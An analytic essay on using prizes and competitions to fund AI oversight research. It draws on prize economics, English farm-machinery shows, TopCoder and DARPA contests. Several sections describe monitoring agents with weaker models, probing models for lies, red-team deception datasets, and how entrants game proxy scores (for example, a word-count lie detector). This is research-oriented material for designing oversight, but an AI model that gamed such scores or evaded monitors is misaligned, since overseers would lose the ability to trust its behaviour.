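# Designing Prizes and Competitions That Advance AI Oversight

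## What a prize pays for, and why AI oversight is hard to score

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for meeting a stated goal. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude to within 30 miles, and a Yorkshire clockmaker built the first marine chronometer in response. Such prizes became less common as patents and research grants took over, then came back in the 1990s. Sponsors have since offered money for private spacecraft, efficient cars and better ways to transport vaccines. More recently they have offered it for AI oversight, the methods people use to find out what an AI system is doing or would do, and to correct it.

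A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, honours past work and sets no particular target. In a challenge competition, organisers score entries to the same task against each other under common rules. An inducement prize can be offered through such a competition or through a race to a fixed mark, as the longitude prize was. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that has run more than 100 prizes, notes that a race favours speed, while paying the best entry at a deadline favours quality and novelty but makes judging harder.

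### What the sponsor has to check

Sponsors can also buy research with contracts and grants, which differ from prizes in what the sponsor must be able to check.

With a contract, the sponsor pays for effort on specified work, so somebody has to write the specification and make sure the contractor follows it. Drawing on experience at NASA, Jason Crusan told a workshop that fixed-price contracts work best when the agency can name the deliverables and dates, while prizes work best when it can state a problem that needs solving (National Academies, *The Role of Inducement Prizes*, 2020).

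A sponsor awards a grant based on how promising the proposed work is, and the grantee keeps the money even if the method fails. For example, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences supports work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations in order to explain or predict its behaviour. Its grants run from $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* says that reviewers look for sound method, feasibility and potential impact.

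A prize pays for actual results, while a grant pays for predicted success, as the Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2006) points out. The sponsor of a prize does not need to know which team is most capable or how hard anyone worked, but it does need to recognise success.

Research contracts often fail because the sponsor cannot observe the researcher's effort and no court could verify the result. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) describes how a tournament with a preset prize avoids both problems. The sponsor has to pay someone, so it gains nothing by understating the quality of the entries, and it only has to rank them. Ranking still requires telling better work from worse, which is the hard part in AI oversight.

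### When a team enters

A team that cares only about the money enters if p × W ≥ C, where p is its chance of winning, W is the prize and C is its cost of competing. Suppose 20 equally able teams compete for a single $1 million prize. Each has a 1 in 20 chance of winning, so entry is worth $50,000 on average. The prize will therefore support roughly that much effort from each team, including the winner, or a twentieth of the prize. The smallest of the Schmidt Sciences grants is six times as large as the $50,000 each team can afford to spend.

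In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) worked out when teams will together spend the full value of the prize. In their model, each attempt at the problem costs c, and a team stops when it has a result good enough to submit. If N teams compete for a prize of W and can make as many attempts as they like, each should hold out for a result in the top Nc/W of what an attempt can produce. With 20 teams, a $1 million prize and a cost of $5,000 per attempt, each team waits for a result in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts and $50,000 on average. With 40 teams, each settles for a result in the top 20%, which takes about five attempts and $25,000. Total spending is $1 million either way, so the average entrant makes no profit.

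A limit on attempts changes this. The teams' combined spending is then less than the prize, and if attempts cost little, an extra rival can make every team hold out for a better result. Ozdenoren and Erkurt present this effect of an extra rival as a correction to Taylor, in whose model teams always lowered their standards as more rivals entered.

Real teams sometimes spend far more than the condition allows. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft that could reach space twice in two weeks. If the cash were the only reward, each of the 26 teams could have justified spending about $385,000. Together they spent over $100 million, or nearly $4 million each, according to research by Luciano Kay that Challenge Works summarises. Many wanted credibility and publicity, and the winner signed a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic soon afterwards.

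Such rewards can be added to the calculation. Later business that only the winner gets counts as part of the prize, while the reputation that every respectable entrant gains is added separately because it doesn't depend on winning. If winning the 20-team contest also brought $1 million of business, and taking part were worth $20,000 to each team, the contest could support $120,000 of effort per team instead of $50,000.

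The evidence does not settle how far prestige can replace cash. Medals seem to have been more effective than money at the English farm-machinery shows of 1839–1939. But Heidi Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* (2012) describes a ten-day experiment in which more than 500 programmers worked on a NASA problem, and a $1,000 cash prize nearly doubled their performance.

The condition also leaves out cash flow. A prize arrives after the work, so academics may be able to enter only if another funder is already paying for the research. Losers who covered their own costs may also be reluctant to enter again. Philip Brookins suggested at the National Academies workshop that sponsors might reimburse more of the entrants, to keep enough competitors for the next contest.

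### What the reviews conclude

Most reviewers accept a rule of thumb: use a prize when the goal is clear and the route to it is not. The UK government commissioned a review for a possible data prize, Challenge Works and DeepSeer's *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), which lists five tests:

- The problem is well defined, with a clear goal.
- Opening it to a wider pool of people will produce better solutions.
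- Somebody will adopt the solutions or take them to market.
- A prize will speed up progress.
- The incentive is enough to motivate entrants.

According to the National Academies workshop, European Commission officials set a stricter condition for their own prizes, requiring that they be able to verify results against objective standards. Williams argues that grants suit basic research better than prizes do because sponsors can rarely define its output in advance.

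A clear goal can still be the wrong one. The physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 for a working electric motor no larger than one sixty-fourth of a cubic inch, hoping to prompt new methods of working at tiny scales. An engineer won the money by building the motor with conventional tools, which did not advance the science. The Rockefeller Foundation, by contrast, set a goal that was too hard. It offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea or chlamydia that was 99 percent accurate, cost under 25 cents and needed almost no training to use, and nobody ever claimed the prize.

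The evidence behind all this advice is thin. Williams found that sponsors had paid out all but a handful of roughly 200 prizes on one list, but explained that this proves little because a sponsor may well choose a goal that firms are already pursuing. Very few studies have tried to establish what would have happened without the prize. Fourteen years later, Challenge Works opens its review by calling prizes "a proven tool" and a few pages on concedes "a lack of robust empirical evidence". The concession deserves more weight because Challenge Works runs prizes as a business. In 2023 Challenge Works and DeepSeer knew of no experiment that compared a prize directly with a grant programme, though they add, fairly, that rigorous evidence for grants is scarce too. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) recommended starting with prizes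 of $200,000 to $2 million while planning larger ones, and nothing learned since suggests that was too cautious.

Reviewers and theorists also disagree about how to divide the money. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons, which Challenge Works describes. Entrants designed software to help small Mexican healthcare providers share equipment. Half the trial offered a single prize of $15,000, and the other half split the same sum among the ten best proposals. About a third of participants in each half submitted something, and average quality was similar, but the single prize drew more novel work. Teams accounted for nearly all of the difference. Their projects were about 25 percent more novel under the single prize, while individuals' projects were about equally novel under both.

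Theoretical results are mixed on whether to award one prize or several. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) show in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that when contestants choose how much risk to take, a single prize gets the most effort under a wide range of cost assumptions. But Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) found in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that sharing the prize becomes optimal when luck occasionally produces extreme results. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, the split makes no difference provided last place earns nothing. A sponsor who wants unusual ideas from teams has some reason to pay one winner, but a $15,000 trial that measured novelty offers little guidance to one who wants several dependable tools.

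The evidence is better on the number of competitors. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani studied 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors lowered average performance but raised the chance of one outstanding entry. For problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, the second effect outweighed the first. Oversight research seems to be that kind of problem, which favours open entry.

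### Why the right answer is missing

A company that lets an AI agent edit its software might have a second, weaker model read each action and alert an engineer when one looks malicious. This is a black-box method of AI oversight because it uses only the agent's inputs and outputs. Interpretability research is white-box because it uses the model's weights and internal activity. For example, a researcher might record a language model's internal activity while it gives honest and dishonest answers, fit a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and run it on answers nobody has checked. Schmidt Sciences describes the aim as inspecting "what models are thinking, and not merely what they are saying".

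An examiner could test a longitude method by sailing to a port whose position was already mapped. AI contests have no equivalent check for the flaws that matter most, so they score a stand-in. The funder Coefficient Giving says it cares more about misbehaviour that arises when nobody is trying to cause it than about harm a user has asked for. If no one has noticed a model's tendency to misbehave in this way, the organisers have no answer key. Once someone has noticed it, they can write the key, but they are then testing whether entrants can find a flaw that people already know how to find.

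Schmidt Sciences is backing one such contest, in which "red teams" supply examples of deception and "blue teams" try to detect them without knowing in advance what they are looking for. In the call for red teams, Cadenza Labs (2026) asks for datasets of lies that the model itself produces, offers a further $15,000 to teams whose data meet an agreed specification, and requires applicants to explain how they will verify the labels. Verifying labels is hard because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Calling it a lie requires evidence that the model had the true answer available, so the answer key depends on research that could be wrong.

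Other organisers pick something easier to establish. Entrants to the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* predict whether a given model responds to a given problem robustly. Organisers can check robustness by running the model, but they cannot run it long enough to show that it would never deceive anyone. Some contests use planted flaws, which organisers put into a model so that they know the right answer. The company Martian explains in *Martian Interpretability Challenge* that its $1 million prize focuses on models that write code partly because code is testable.

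In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment (giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) in enough detail for a technical prize. Delaney is more hopeful about catching a misbehaving model with a weaker supervisor, and about some interpretability problems, but warns that interpretability research could change enough within a year to make a narrowly written prize outdated. Tasks that sponsors can score more exactly tend to be less closely related to the problems that worry them.

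When a contest's score doesn't fully match its goal, entrants can game it, which means raising the score without advancing the goal, whether or not the rules forbid it. Feynman's engineer did this without breaking a rule. In a lie-detection contest, if the lies in the dataset happened to be longer than the truths, a program that only counted words would score well without detecting dishonesty. Entrants might not even intend this, because an automated search for a high score will find the word count by itself. Alberto Galasso, Matthew Mitchell and Gábor Virág showed in a 2018 model, which Challenge Works summarises, that entrants competing only for a cash prize will rationally neglect whatever the rules do not measure. Their remedy is to let winners keep the patent, so that the market rewards the neglected qualities. An oversight contest that asks for published methods loses much of that incentive,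 so it has to give entrants another reason to care whether their tools work outside the contest.

A method transfers if it keeps working on new models and tasks when used by people who did not build it. Martian's criticism of current interpretability is largely about transfer. It says the work often does not help in real engineering and that narrow successes do not generalise. A high score cannot establish that a method will transfer, because real use involves distribution shift, meaning that the cases the method is applied to differ from those it was built on.

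To judge whether a contest advanced a technology or only produced a winner, it helps to know what the organisers scored, what they hid from entrants, what baseline they used and who used the result afterwards. The scored task stands in for the real goal, so comparing the two shows how far apart they were. Scoring entries on a hidden test set, made of cases entrants never see, stops them from memorising answers, although repeated submissions can still leak information through the scores. The baseline is the simplest competent method for the task; a detector that is right 90 percent of the time is a poor return on $1 million if counting words is right 88 percent of the time. Later use is the most direct evidence that a result carries over beyond the contest, but sponsors often fail to collect it. According to Challenge Works and DeepSeer, McKinsey reported in 2009 that more than 40 percent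 of prizes had no evaluation of their impact.

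## English farm-machinery prizes, 1839–1939

The Royal Agricultural Society of England is one of the few sponsors that kept the records needed to find out whether their prizes worked. From 1839 it held an annual show with prizes for new farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matches entrants and winners from 98 shows, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, against British patents. It is probably the best statistical evidence that prizes increase invention.

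### How the competitions worked

The Society moved the show to a different town each year. Machines were easier to test at rural sites, but industrial districts attracted more visitors. A typical show drew about 100,000 people. A year before each show, the Society published a schedule of the machines it wanted and the prize for each. Judges could also reward good machines that were not on the schedule. Anyone could compete, and inventors could enter machines they had already patented.

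Engineers tested the machines at work, with reapers cutting crops on farms during the summer harvest. For the plough trials, the Society's consulting engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard the horses had to pull, and judges timed each team as it worked a plot. When the Society offered £500 for a steam cultivator in 1856, the baseline was the time and labour of ploughing the same area with horses. From 1847 the judges kept the public out until they had finished, which made cheating harder, and then published detailed reports.

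They also refused to award prizes to machines that did not work well enough. In 1877 the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind cut corn into sheaves. The judges rejected every entry, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. They kept the competition open, and McCormick won a year later with an improved machine.

By the mid-1850s the shows were attracting more entries than the engineers could test, so the Society rotated its prizes on a three-year cycle from 1856 to 1872. One year's prizes went to machines for tillage and drainage, the next year's to machines for growing and harvesting crops, and the third year's to machines that prepared crops for market or food for cattle.

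### Separating the prizes from the trend

Suppose patents on steam engines rose after the Society offered prizes for them. Engines might have been improving anyway, and the Society might have chosen them for that very reason. To deal with this, Brunt and colleagues sorted the patents into ten categories, such as ploughs and engines, and estimated the following relationship for each category in each year:

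log(expected patents) = a × log(prize money) + b × medals + category effect + year effect + category trend

The category effect covers permanent differences between technologies, such as the gap between engines, which averaged about 500 patents a year, and planting machinery, which averaged only one. The year effect covers anything that affected every category at once, such as a cut in patent fees. Each category also has its own trend curve, so steady growth in engine patents is not attributed to engine prizes. With these controls, the estimated effect of prizes depends on whether ploughs, for example, drew more patents than their own trend predicted in the years when the Society had offered more for ploughs.

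Brunt and colleagues counted each patent in the year the inventor applied for it. They looked for an effect in the year of the show because entrants applied most often then.

From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among categories in an order it had fixed in 1855, without knowing when breakthroughs would come. In those years, it could not have offered prizes in a category because it saw that category was about to take off. In 1868 a writer in its own journal complained that the system might force the Society to wait two years before announcing an improvement.

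To account for patent quality, Brunt and colleagues also ran the analysis on patents whose owners had paid £50 to keep them in force after the third year. Owners paid this fee for between 26 and 33 percent of patents.

### Medals, money and the size of the effect

The prizes clearly attracted entries. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category raised entries by about 7 percent, and each additional medal raised them by 12 percent. But the century as a whole shows no reliable effect on patents. That appears only in the rotation years:

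| Offered a year ahead, 1856–1872 | Entries | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the prize money | +12% | under +1% | no reliable effect |
| One more medal of any kind | no reliable effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +144% | +16% | +23% |
| One more gold medal, allowing for prize money | no reliable effect | +12% | no reliable effect |

The estimates are higher for the rotation period than for the whole century, which is puzzling. If the Society had been backing technologies that were already taking off, the whole-century estimates would be too high, and the rotation estimates should be lower. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation gave inventors more time to prepare. That is plausible, but the rotation estimates come from only ten categories and 17 years, so a few unusual years could have changed them substantially.

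Some results also changed between drafts. The main estimate in the 2008 draft was that an additional medal raised the number of renewed patents by 33 percent. The 2011 version finds no reliable effect outside the rotation years. The estimate for the rotation years changed less, falling from 20 or 21 percent to 18 percent.

The evidence for Brunt and colleagues' conclusion that medals were more effective than money is weaker than it looks. They compare one more gold medal with twice as much cash, which are not equivalent offers. The Society also tended to put extra money into the categories where it offered gold medals. Once the analysis allows for the money, the effect of a gold medal on entries in the rotation years drops from 144 percent to an unreliable 11 percent, although it stays large in a version that replaces the year effects with the previous year's entries and attendance. There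 is also little data on gold medals, because the Society offered only 16 in the whole century.

There is better evidence that the size of a cash prize mattered little. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by about 23 percent, but larger prizes did not attract more entrants. The average winner received about a third of the price of one machine, and manufacturers said in 1848 that even the winners did not recover their costs. Winners did gain an award they could advertise to farmers.

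### Whether the machines got better

Some of the extra patents may reflect more filing rather than more invention. An 1851 law let inventors exhibit an unpatented machine and still patent it if they applied within six months of the show, so some inventors may have filed only because they were about to show in public a machine they would have built anyway.

Inventors could also have delayed their applications until their category was up for a prize. Suppose a category normally produces 100 patents a year, and inventors hold back five from each of the two years without prizes. The counts become 95, 95 and 110. The prize year then has 16 percent more patents than either of the others, although the three-year total has not changed. The rotation made such delays easier. This is a problem because the whole effect on patents comes from the rotation years.

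Brunt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their best answer to the first comes from inventors who never entered the competitions. These inventors' patents rose by 17 to 20 percent when the Society offered a gold medal, perhaps because they learned from the schedule what farmers needed. But some of them may still have exhibited, since only a few percent of the machines on display were competing for a prize.

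Another possibility is that inventors moved from one kind of machine to another. Brunt and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, but their test on entrants relied on only 95 people who had switched. They estimated that a gold medal raised the odds of switching by half, but the margin of error included no effect.

Renewals are a better sign of value than applications, because renewing a patent cost £50. But a medal can make a patent worth renewing by helping to sell the machine, even if the machine is no better. The direct evidence of improvement is mostly testimony, such as *Scientific American*'s remark in 1874 that the trials had shown "a most extraordinary improvement in the engines". The judges' measurements of pulling force and speed would be a better test than patents, but Brunt and colleagues did not analyse them. The prizes probably increased inventive activity, at least in the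 rotation years, but how much they improved the machines is unknown.

The study also cannot show whether the field trials mattered more than the reward, because the two came together. The Society's spending is some evidence that the trials mattered a great deal. They cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, while cash awards averaged only about £150 a show over the century. A medal was good advertising because farmers had reason to trust the trials behind it.

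### The case against prize committees

The economic historian Zorina Khan argues in *Inventing Prizes* (2015) that committees of this period often rewarded the wrong people or the wrong work. Her main English example is the Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, which refused prizes to patented inventions. Inventors patented their valuable ideas and left the Society with minor ones. For example, Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, and the Society gave its gold medal to a small improvement on it. By 1782 only 7.3 percent of its prize money had gone to manufacturing. One of its secretaries later regretted that it had rewarded minor changes to obsolete spinning wheels while Watt and Hargreaves never appeared on its early lists. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan found that the Society's prizes were negatively related to the areas where important discoveries were later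 made.

Social standing mattered too. Humphry Davy and George Stephenson both devised a safety lamp for miners. Davy, who was well connected, received £2,000, and the uneducated Stephenson got 100 guineas. Khan's *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* found that awards at fairs in Massachusetts were largely unpredictable and unrelated to an invention's commercial success. Winners tended to be wealthier and have higher-status occupations than patentees in general.

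Khan cites the farm-machinery study without disputing it. Brunt and colleagues wrote before she did, but what they found is evidence against much of her criticism of prizes. The agricultural society accepted patented machines, so it had no rule that drove away the best inventors. Its judges could use measurements. Established manufacturers complained about competition from newcomers, and one protested in 1856 that "there is no knowing where will be the end to it". The winners lived 114 miles from the show on average, which suggests that the judges did not favour local firms.

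The contrast between the two societies suggests that a committee can do reasonably well if it admits the best work and tests it. It still has to decide what to reward, and Khan's criticism applies here. The rotation treated different kinds of machine much the same even after progress on some had levelled off, which is partly why the Society abandoned it. Brunt and colleagues did not check whether winning machines outsold the losers, so they cannot rebut her finding from Massachusetts.

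### How many entrants a contest needs

The farm shows attracted more competitors, which helps only if a larger field produces a better winner. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Contestants competed directly against the others in their "room" of up to 20 people, and everyone had 75 minutes to solve three problems, which were the same in every room. Some people signed up and never appeared, so the rooms differed in size largely by chance. This made it possible to compare results in larger and smaller rooms, after adjusting for the contestants' skill ratings.

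Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, from an average of about 283. The best score in the room hardly changed.

Adding competitors increases the number of attempts but can weaken each person's effort. If 15 people each have a 5 percent chance of finding an excellent solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent. If there are 20 people and the extra competition cuts each person's chance to 4.5 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 60 percent. But if it cuts each person's chance to 3.5 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent, which is lower than with 15 people.

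Which effect is larger depends on the problem. About half of TopCoder's problems drew on a single field of knowledge and usually had a standard method of solution. Each additional rival lowered the average score on these problems by 8.1 points and the best score by 5.5. The other problems combined several fields, and it was much less clear how to approach them. Each additional rival lowered the average score on these by only 2.3 points and raised the best score by 2.2. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically reliable, but the 2.2-point gain is small compared with the margins of error. A cautious reading is that extra rivals do not harm the best result on uncertain problems and may improve it.

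These tasks were short, and nearly all the rooms held 15 to 20 people who had already decided to take part. In a contest that lasts months, a strong team might see a crowded field and stay out. Theory does not settle how the strongest contestants will react. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier model and shows that some experts may work harder as the field grows, because their best rival is likely to be stronger. At TopCoder, high scores fell more than middling ones, although the scoring scale may explain that.

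### What could carry over to new software methods

The result on the number of entrants should apply to methods that nobody yet knows how to build well, provided the organisers can recognise the best entry. TopCoder could do this because it checked each program against hundreds of test cases. If the scoring is noisy, having more entrants also makes it more likely that the top score is due to luck, so the organisers would need to retest the leading entries on new cases.

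Prestige is harder to transfer to AI oversight prizes. A medal helped to sell ploughs, and a high TopCoder rating could help a programmer get a job at Google or Microsoft. Only about a third of TopCoder contests paid cash, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance when they did. An award from an unknown organisation for a method that has no users yet may do very little for the winner, in which case the cash has to provide more of the incentive.

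Testing entries under working conditions seems worth copying, and so does withholding the prize when nothing is good enough. But software is harder to test than farm machinery, because a programmer can easily write code that works only on the test cases, even by accident. It would be difficult to build a reaper that worked only in the field where the judges tried it.

TopCoder partly remedied this by letting contestants read their rivals' code after the programming stage and submit a test case they expected it to fail. Contestants gained 50 points for a successful challenge and lost 25 for a failed one, so a challenge was worth trying whenever the chance of success was better than one in three. TopCoder then added each successful case to the tests that everyone's code had to pass.

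## DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles and automated bug repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run contests that test software on practical tasks, much as farm-show judges could test a reaper by seeing whether it cut a crop in the field. In one series, driverless vehicles had to cross a desert and later drive through mock city streets. In another, automated systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used programs. Both series had more than one round with much the same goal, so entrants and organisers could learn from failed attempts.

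### The races

Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and had recently given DARPA the power to award prizes. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours without human help. According to DARPA's (2006) report to Congress on the first two races, 15 vehicles competed. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about seven miles before taking a hairpin turn too fast, and others never moved. The next day DARPA announced a second race, and later doubled the prize.

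| Race | First prize | Course | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $1 million | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None |
| 2005 | $2 million | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 within ten hours |
| 2007 | $2 million | About 60 miles of mock city streets | 11 | 6 |

Stanford University won the 2005 race in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next car. All but one of the 23 starters went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. Carnegie Mellon won the third race, the Urban Challenge, which was harder because vehicles had to obey traffic rules and share the streets with other cars.

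For the 2005 race, DARPA closed the area around the route to teams ten weeks in advance and gave them the exact route only two hours before they started. Teams could therefore prepare for desert driving in general but couldn't tune their cars to particular bends.

With 195 applicants, DARPA also needed a way to narrow the field without testing every vehicle at length. It watched a five-minute video from each of 136 teams, then sent staff to see 118 of the vehicles drive a 200-metre course. It invited 43 teams to a longer trial at a speedway and chose 23 of them to race in the desert. Scores at each stage correlated well with results in the race, so the early tests seem to have picked the right teams.

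Running the 2005 event cost DARPA about $7.8 million, nearly four times the prize. The Royal Agricultural Society had also spent far more on its trials than on its awards.

### What changed in 19 months

DARPA described the 2005 event as largely a software race, since every vehicle that started was mechanically able to finish. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm is good evidence for this, because the same vehicle drove seven miles in 2004 and came second in 2005.

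Stanford started with an ordinary Volkswagen and concentrated on the software. Five laser scanners, a camera and a radar fed a map of where the car could drive, and the software used the map to choose a direction and speed. The lasers measured the ground accurately but only at short range, so the software used the camera to find safe ground farther ahead. It learned how nearby patches that the laser data showed were safe looked in the camera image, then searched the image for similar ground. It kept relearning as the surface changed, so the team didn't have to write rules for every kind of sand and gravel.

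Stanford also tested early. The team formed in July 2004, had a rough version of the whole system in the desert by December, and drove many hundreds of miles before the race. A separate group did the testing.

The second round brought in new teams as well as giving earlier ones another try. In 2005, 160 of the 195 applicants were new, and the winner had not raced in 2004. The first race had shown everyone where vehicles failed. DARPA also made each team write a technical paper and published them all. The goal barely changed, so the two results are easy to compare, which is rare for research prizes, although the comparison is not exact because the routes were different.

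### Earlier grants and later industry

Government agencies had funded research on driverless vehicles since the 1980s. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while the researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. The rules for DARPA's 2005 race barred teams from charging expenses to government contracts, but team members could still use what they had learned on earlier contracts. Three of the five finishers came from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which both had large robotics or AI laboratories. The races mostly got people to combine and test techniques that grants had already helped to develop.

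Newcomers did well too. One team began at a Louisiana insurance company and would probably not have won a grant, but it came fourth, with an average speed less than 2 miles per hour below the winner's.

DARPA gave 11 chosen teams up to $1 million each for development before the Urban Challenge, its third driverless-vehicle contest. The contest was therefore partly a grant programme, which weakens any claim that the prize alone produced the result.

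Many of the contestants went on to help build the driverless-car industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless-car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, joined him and later ran the project. It became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

Team DAD covered only 26 miles in 2005 and finished twelfth, but it had built one of the contests' most useful inventions, a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that scanned in every direction. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used a later version sold by Velodyne, the team founder's company. The only prize in 2005 was for the fastest car, so Team DAD won nothing for its sensor. An oversight contest that scores only complete systems could likewise fail to reward a useful component.

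The races probably brought commercial driverless cars forward, but nobody can say by how many years, because no similar field went without a race for comparison. DARPA (2014) quotes one of its own officials calling the entrants' fresh thinking "the spark" for the major advances that followed. Laser scanners and computers were improving anyway, and carmakers had their own reasons to want the technology. But two races produced a vehicle that could cross a desert at speed, which two decades of grants had not done, and Google recruited heavily from the teams. The military goal that prompted the races went unmet in 2015.

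### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored repairs

From 2014 to 2016 DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs attacked and defended simplified software on an artificial computer system. From 2023 to 2025 it ran a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the successor's winners, explains that this contest instead used real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark.

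After a semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven finalists from the 42 entrants and awarded them $2 million each. These mid-contest awards reduced the usual problem that prize money arrives only after the work is done. The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

The final lasted about 143 hours, and the systems had to run without human help. Each team had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. Their group includes organisers and several finalists, and many of its members come from the winning team, so they had unusual access but also an interest in the result.

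The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past flaws, because a language model might have seen the originals in training. In some tasks a system had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent change. It could score with four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, such as by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
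| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on whether an automated warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the evidence and patch for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste, so a patch earned three times as much as proof that the flaw existed. For the first three kinds of submission, a system got full marks if it answered at once and half marks at the deadline. DARPA (2025) gave credit for real flaws as well as planted ones.

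DARPA also reduced a team's score on each task according to the share of its submissions that were correct. A team that was right half the time lost 6 percent of its score, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions.

This penalty did little to discourage guessing. Suppose a system has one correct patch worth six points and is considering submitting a second. A correct second patch would raise the total to 12, while a wrong one would reduce it by 6 percent, to 5.6. Leaving bundles aside, the guess is worth making if it has even a 6 percent chance of being right. The people who maintain an open-source project would not want patches that are so unlikely to be correct.

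The penalty becomes severe only when most of a team's answers are wrong. Just 32 percent of the patches from Theori, a security company, were correct, and the penalty reduced its score by 16.3 points. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, another security company, which won $1.5 million more for finishing second.

The semifinal revealed mistakes in the organisers' rules. Systems earned credit for a patch only if they had first proved that the flaw existed, which hurt those that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the combined inputs that the teams had found. They also held three unscored practice rounds beforehand.

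### What the final produced

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent. They patched 43, which is 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found. DARPA's announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), in one place mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified.

In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. The improvement by the final was large, but the desert races give a cleaner comparison because the seven finalists here were the best of the 42 teams and had larger budgets in the final. They also had newer language models, which would have improved without a contest.

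The count of real flaws has changed. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics then reproduced 27 issues, but some did not matter to maintainers. The maintainers of one document library, for example, warn users that opening a file can cause any kind of error, so they don't treat an error as a security flaw. In other projects, maintainers had fixed the problem before the report arrived.

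DARPA's most widely repeated figure is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a "task" as any successful submission, including a verdict on a warning, so $152 is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single user would pay less, because the teams duplicated one another's work. Trail of Bits (2025) reports spending $181 per point, which comes to about $40,000 for the 28 flaws it found, or $1,400 each. None of these figures includes the two years of development.

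### Reliability, baselines and wrong patches

Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first but stopped making progress partway through, possibly because one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and stopped working, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. A third generated good patches but failed to submit most of them.

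It was partly fair for reliability to affect the ranking, since a tool that crashes on a large program is not much use. But this makes the ranking little guide to which techniques were best. The organisers had designed their records for running the contest rather than explaining its results, and often could not tell whether a system had failed to solve a problem or had stopped working.

DARPA did not enter a baseline system of its own, but Zhang and colleagues later built one. They looked for flaws with ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs until it fails, and found 34 of the 63 flaws. To test repair, they gave two simple AI coding agents an input that triggered each flaw. One agent fixed 31 and the other 33. They concluded that a system that applied these simple methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

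The plain methods had easier conditions, though. The fuzzer ran only where a flaw was known to be findable, and the two agents did not have to find the flaws they were asked to fix. Six of the seven finalists also found flaws that fuzzing missed, mostly because language models could work out what complicated input a program would accept. Together, the finalists patched 16 flaws that neither agent could fix. If the organisers had published the baseline's score beforehand, teams would have known which problems still needed new ideas and which mainly needed dependable engineering.

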